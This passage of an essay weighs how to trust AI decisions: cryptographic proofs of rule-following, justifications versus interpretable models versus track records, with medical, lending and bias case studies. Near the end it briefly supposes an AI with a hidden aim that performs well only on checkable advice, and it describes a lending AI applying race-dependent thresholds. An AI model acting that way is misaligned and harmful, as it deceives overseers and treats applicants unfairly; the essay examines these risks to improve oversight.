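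But an honest company may also refuse to provide a proof, because proofs are expensive or because it doubts that they protect its secrets. Suppose one company in ten is cheating and every cheat refuses. If 60 per cent of honest companies also refuse because of the cost, a refusal raises the chance that a company is cheating only from 10 to 16 per cent. If proofs become so cheap that just 5 per cent of honest companies refuse, a refusal raises that chance to 69 per cent. For large AI models, refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating today, but it could become strong evidence if costs keep falling.

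One commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could currently prove in zero knowledge that a cloud provider hadn't trained on its customers' data, because there is so much data. Another pointed out that giving any outsider access to a system creates some security risk, and thought that advocates of a check should usually have to show that the risk is worth taking.

### Secrets the public should see

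Proofs could also make it easier for companies to hide things that people ought to know. A company might advertise that it has "mathematically proven" that it treats everyone the same, and use this to justify keeping a bad rule secret. It would probably also prove only the claims that make it look good.

Kroll and colleagues defend some secrecy. They argue that it can protect privacy and trade secrets, and that tax evaders would change their returns if they knew what triggers an audit. They add that courts often work with partial information, for instance when they seal the records of young offenders. A commitment also makes later disclosure more reliable. If a court orders the council to reveal its program, the judge can confirm that it is the one the council committed to before the lottery.

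These reasons usually justify hiding only part of a system. The council has a good reason to hide its tests for fake applications, but not its rules about who may rent an allotment. In the visa lottery, the law already makes the rule public, and mainly the applicants' data needs protection. Proofs are useful even for a completely public rule, because publishing a rule doesn't show that anyone followed it.

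The objection is strongest for faults that nobody has thought to ask about, such as a secret test that rejects everyone on a certain street. Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require companies either to use such proofs or to disclose their code and data, at least to courts. Requiring both would be safer for important decisions. An independent auditor could then read the secret tests, and the commitment would let her confirm that they were the ones the council used.

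## A treatment recommendation: inner workings, reasons or track record

A cryptographic proof could show a doctor that her hospital's AI ran the promised model, but not whether she should follow its advice. The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu imagine a doctor, Susan, who has to decide this. Her patient Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Susan is inclined to recommend these treatments, but the AI recommends palliative care, which would ease his symptoms without trying to shrink the tumour.

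In the story, the AI's recommendation is right. Dave comes from a culture in which food matters a great deal, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy meals with his community. Susan typed his background into her notes but overlooked it when she compared the treatments. The AI didn't reason about food either. It relied partly on Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with such preferences.

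Muralidharan and Savulescu think Susan and Dave need reasons that show why palliative care is right for him, even if those reasons played no part in the AI's calculation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would give them a model simple enough to follow. The philosopher Alex London would ask how well the AI has performed in tests.

### What makes the decision right

The case for justifiability rests on a distinction between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. Getting the test was his motivating reason, and it explains why he donated. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, so the normative reasons favoured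 seeing the doctor.

An AI may have no motives, but Dave's ethnic group plays a role in its recommendation similar to that of a motive. If Susan learned only that the AI had taken his ethnic group into account, she might reject good advice as prejudiced. Learning why food matters so much to Dave would show her what she had missed.

Babic and colleagues compare this to an American appeals court, which generally reviews a trial judge's stated reasons without asking what motivated the decision. They admit that evidence of a bribe would be an exception. Likewise, a hospital would want to know if a company had trained its AI to favour cheap treatments, even if every recommendation came with respectable reasons.

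Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a system in which an opaque model makes the recommendation and a second model, trained on medicine, moral philosophy and other subjects, generates arguments for it. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu say in *Three Observations about Justifying AI* that similar systems already exist for images. For example, one program identifies a bird as a western grebe and another justifies the identification. Babic and colleagues, by contrast, do not regard justification as an automated process.

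Susan needs reasons even if she already knows that the AI is more reliable than she is. Suppose that for 1,000 past patients, the AI chose the right one of two treatments 900 times and Susan 800 times. They were both right about 750 patients and both wrong about 50, so they disagreed about the other 200. The AI was right about 150 of these, or 75 per cent, compared with 90 per cent overall. The lower figure is more useful to Susan when she and the AI disagree about Dave, but she can't use it to work out whether he is one of the exceptions. She could use the fact about food to do that.

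### Fairness, planning, challenge and trust

People usually want transparency for some further purpose. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider four such purposes and argue that justifiability serves each at least as well.

Muralidharan and Savulescu illustrate fairness with a bank whose AI refuses Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680. The second model's justification is that his score is below 720. But the AI refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either limit would be reasonable if it applied to everyone, so a banker who sees one case at a time doesn't notice the difference. Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend that the bank regularly compare its justifications, which should reveal the two limits. They add that finding race in a formula wouldn't prove the formula unfair, because past injustice affects people's ability to repay, and even an accurate forecast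 may reflect that. Still, anyone who could read this AI's rule would have seen the two limits before the bank refused Sam. Comparing justifications takes many cases, and it may fail if one applicant's justification is based on credit score and another's on income.

Planning means finding out how to get a better decision next time. If the AI counts Sam's race against him, knowing this won't help him plan, since he can't change it. Muralidharan and Savulescu say he only has to meet the standards that a reasonable banker would apply to the AI's reasons. That works if the banker judges those reasons herself. If she usually accepts the AI's answer, Sam might raise his score to 720 and be refused again because of something the justification left out.

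They argue that the only good ground for challenging a decision is that it fails the relevant standard, so Dave can't object to the use of his ethnic group, because palliative care is still best for him. But we know palliative care is best for him only because that is part of the story. A real patient from the same group who cares little about food should object. A justification that mentioned food would let him do so, perhaps more easily than a list of factors would. Such a justification would help him less if the AI had learned its pattern from hospitals that used to deny chemotherapy to people from his group, because the second model might still produce the argument about food.

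As for trust, Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that any attempt to justify a wrong recommendation must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may notice. Being able to check the reasons also lets a doctor take responsibility for the decision. They compare her to a mechanic who promises a refund if the repair fails. People trust that mechanic more than an equally reliable one who makes no such promise. But explanations of an AI's workings may raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field.

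Muralidharan and Savulescu also say that transparency doesn't make an AI more reliable, but Rudin's experience suggests that it can. Her team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the team's methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could interpret the results, it found problems in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

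### A rule that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matches an opaque model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a simple explanation that matched in every case could replace the model.

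Her main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from one county in Florida, three rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

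A program found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point.

Short rules also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

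For Susan, the main benefit would be seeing what the model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the hospital's AI added up points for age, tumour stage and expected side effects, Susan could see that it left out what Dave wants, and she could ask him.

Rudin suggests a law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker law would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate interpretable ones are. The ban would not make decisions about patients and defendants less accurate, though it could eliminate some companies' profits.

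It is less clear how often the ban would apply. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes decision that required an opaque model, but her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age and past offences. Babic and colleagues also favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but object that this is hard for images, text and other complex data, and that an equally accurate simple model may not exist. An AI that reads scans and doctors' notes could easily be such a case. Under the weaker law, the hospital would at least learn how much accuracy it gains by accepting an opaque model.

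### A visible rule can be the wrong rule

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They had its inputs, its outputs and the goal its makers had set, which is unusual for outsiders. They compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The program predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and the hospital automatically selected patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3 per cent for extra care.

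The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients who had just reached the threshold, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, probably in part because they had more trouble getting care. The program treated this lower spending as lower need. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

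If the hospital had published the formula, everyone could have read that it ranked patients by expected cost, and many would have found this sensible because sick people usually cost more. To discover the fault, the researchers had to compare the scores with separate evidence about patients' health, such as diagnoses and blood tests. Knowing what the program was designed to predict then helped them explain the fault and test a remedy. They trained one new model to predict costs and another to predict flare-ups of chronic illness. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7 per cent under the second.

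Muralidharan and Savulescu add that someone must first decide what the extra care is for. If it should go to the sickest patients, expected cost is a bad guide. If it should go to those who would benefit most, we would need to know how closely cost tracks benefit.

The case also shows a problem with relying on a track record. The program had a very good record of predicting costs, but the hospital would have needed a record of how well it identified sick patients.

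### Trusting what works

London points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have done great harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

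On this view, a good test result justifies using an AI only for the task tested. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London argues that the model was right about their risk given the care they usually received, and that it would be dangerous only if someone used it to decide who could do without intensive care. London wants developers to state what each system is for, test it against current practice and keep checking it.

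Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an AI's result if the system that produced it is reliable. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that a result doesn't merely reflect the model's simplifications
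- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) stresses that such evidence comes from outside the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) would also include the record of how well people and the AI perform together, which Susan needs if she makes the final decision.

Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an AI correctly warns that a premature baby is at high risk of infection. One doctor may put safety first by giving antibiotics immediately, while another may do so by waiting for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma would therefore have the AI rank several treatments, and the AI or the doctor describe the risks, so that patients can choose according to their own values.

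*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) replies that an opaque recommendation may already contain hidden value judgements, such as how much pain a longer life is worth. This is a serious problem for Dave. Susan knows that the AI tries to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, but she doesn't know how much it deducts for a year without enjoyable meals.

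An AI's reliability can also change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an AI that correctly learns to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the AI may still predict severe cancer in people who live there and lead surgeons to remove harmless tumours. Developers can update the model, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, warns that the new version may give a different diagnosis for identical symptoms without being more accurate. Hatherley also notes that an AI may outperform doctors overall but do worse than them for a particular group, so it may be unclear which is more reliable for an individual patient.

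### Ninety-nine per cent without reasons, eighty with them

Muralidharan and Savulescu consider an objection from people who care mainly about reliability. If system A is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, and system B gives reasons but is right 80 per cent of the time, then surely, they object, the doctor should follow A when the two disagree.

She usually should. Suppose there are two possible treatments and the systems make their mistakes independently. The chance that A is right and B wrong is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. When they disagree, A is therefore right with a probability of

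$$\frac{0.198}{0.198 + 0.008} \approx 96\%.$$

Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that B's argument may show that A is making one of its rare mistakes with this patient. For example, A may recommend penicillin while B points to an allergy recorded deep in the patient's file. If the doctor finds the entry, she should follow B, however good A's record is.

She shouldn't switch to B just because its argument convinces her. Suppose B's arguments convince her 90 per cent of the time when B is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If B convinces her, there is still an 89 per cent chance that A is right. If B convinced her only 1 per cent of the time when it was wrong, there would be a 78 per cent chance that B was right once it had convinced her. She should switch only if B's argument is of a kind that would convince her at least 25 times as often when B is right as when it is wrong.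 An argument that cites an allergy she can look up may meet that standard, but a fluent account of the patient's best interests probably won't.

If the hospital can afford only one system, B is even harder to defend. To do better with B than by always following A, the doctor would have to catch and correct more than 95 per cent of B's mistakes without rejecting any of its right answers. Muralidharan and Savulescu would prefer a system that is both reliable and justifiable, and a developer could add a second model to A. The second model's arguments could be useful if they drew attention to facts the doctor could check.

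### Reasons made up afterwards

The second model generates arguments for the first model's recommendation whether or not that recommendation is right, so it may produce convincing rationalisations. In experiments, people have often accepted wrong advice because it came with a persuasive explanation.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks a strong demand for explicit reasons makes this problem worse. He compares human thinking to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and people can follow this search. The other part is a neural network that uses what it learned from a huge number of games to evaluate how promising a position is. A programmer could easily make AlphaGo display a few continuations that happen to support the network's evaluation. These continuations might convince a viewer, who would still have almost no idea why the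 network rated the position highly.

Kulveit also sees the opposite danger, that people with a sound intuition sometimes invent a weak argument for it and abandon the intuition when someone refutes the argument. If the second model defended palliative care to Susan with a bad argument about costs, she might refute it and choose chemotherapy, even though the first model was right.

Muralidharan and Savulescu give three replies. The first is that people's failure to spot bad justifications doesn't weaken good ones. The second is that justifiability doesn't replace reliability, and that a more reliable system will produce fewer wrong recommendations to defend. The third is that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning than at producing sound reasoning from scratch, which is why scientists review one another's work.

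The first reply is true but doesn't help Susan tell a good justification from a bad one. The second reply is stronger, but it means much of the protection comes from the system's reliability, which she can learn about only from tests. The third reply is plausible when the second model mentions something she can confirm, such as Dave's feelings about food. It is weaker when the argument depends on medical claims she can't judge, because the model may be better at sounding right than she is at finding mistakes.

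She could also question the system. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers note that people also often invent reasons for what they did, and that we cope by probing their answers and checking whether they are consistent. They recommend treating AI the same way, but concede that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable.

Kulveit recommends saying where a judgement comes from and how accurate similar judgements have been. In his example, someone doubts that a method of organising tasks will help a colleague but can't explain why. The person says that the doubt probably comes from meeting about a hundred people in similar situations, and that such hunches have proved right more than half the time. They don't cite studies that played no part in the judgement. A hospital could describe an opaque AI in the same way.

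### Advice that nobody can check in time

If Dave chooses palliative care, nobody will find out what chemotherapy would have done for him. His doctors can learn only from groups of similar patients, and simple comparisons may mislead them. Patients who choose palliative care may be sicker to begin with, so their earlier deaths wouldn't show that the advice was bad.

Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal that an AI is causing unnecessary treatment. The hospital could show the AI's recommendations to the doctors of a random half of its patients, then compare how long patients in each half live and how they rate their quality of life. This would test the advice as doctors use it, and it would test the right outcome if the hospital measured what patients care about and not just survival.

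A good record needs many cases. Even if the hospital could eventually establish whether each recommendation had been right, it would need 299 recommendations without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the AI is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, because $0.99^{299} \approx 5\%$. If only 20 of those patients came from Dave's community, a perfect record among them would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 14 per cent for people like him. A real trial would show only average differences between the two halves, so it would probably need far more patients.

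It would also take years, and the developer might update the model before the results arrived. In the meantime, the hospital could check forecasts it can test sooner, such as how many patients will develop mouth ulcers within a month of starting chemotherapy. If the AI gives 100 patients a 70 per cent chance of ulcers and about 70 get them, it is probably good at predicting this side effect. That is much weaker evidence about its forecasts of survival. If the system has a hidden aim, it may also perform well only on advice that people can check.

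Even so, a trial could help Dave choose. Suppose it found that patients whose doctors saw the AI's advice died two months earlier on average but could eat normally for five months longer. He couldn't know whether his own case would follow the average, but he could decide whether he would rather have the extra two months of life or the extra five months of eating normally.
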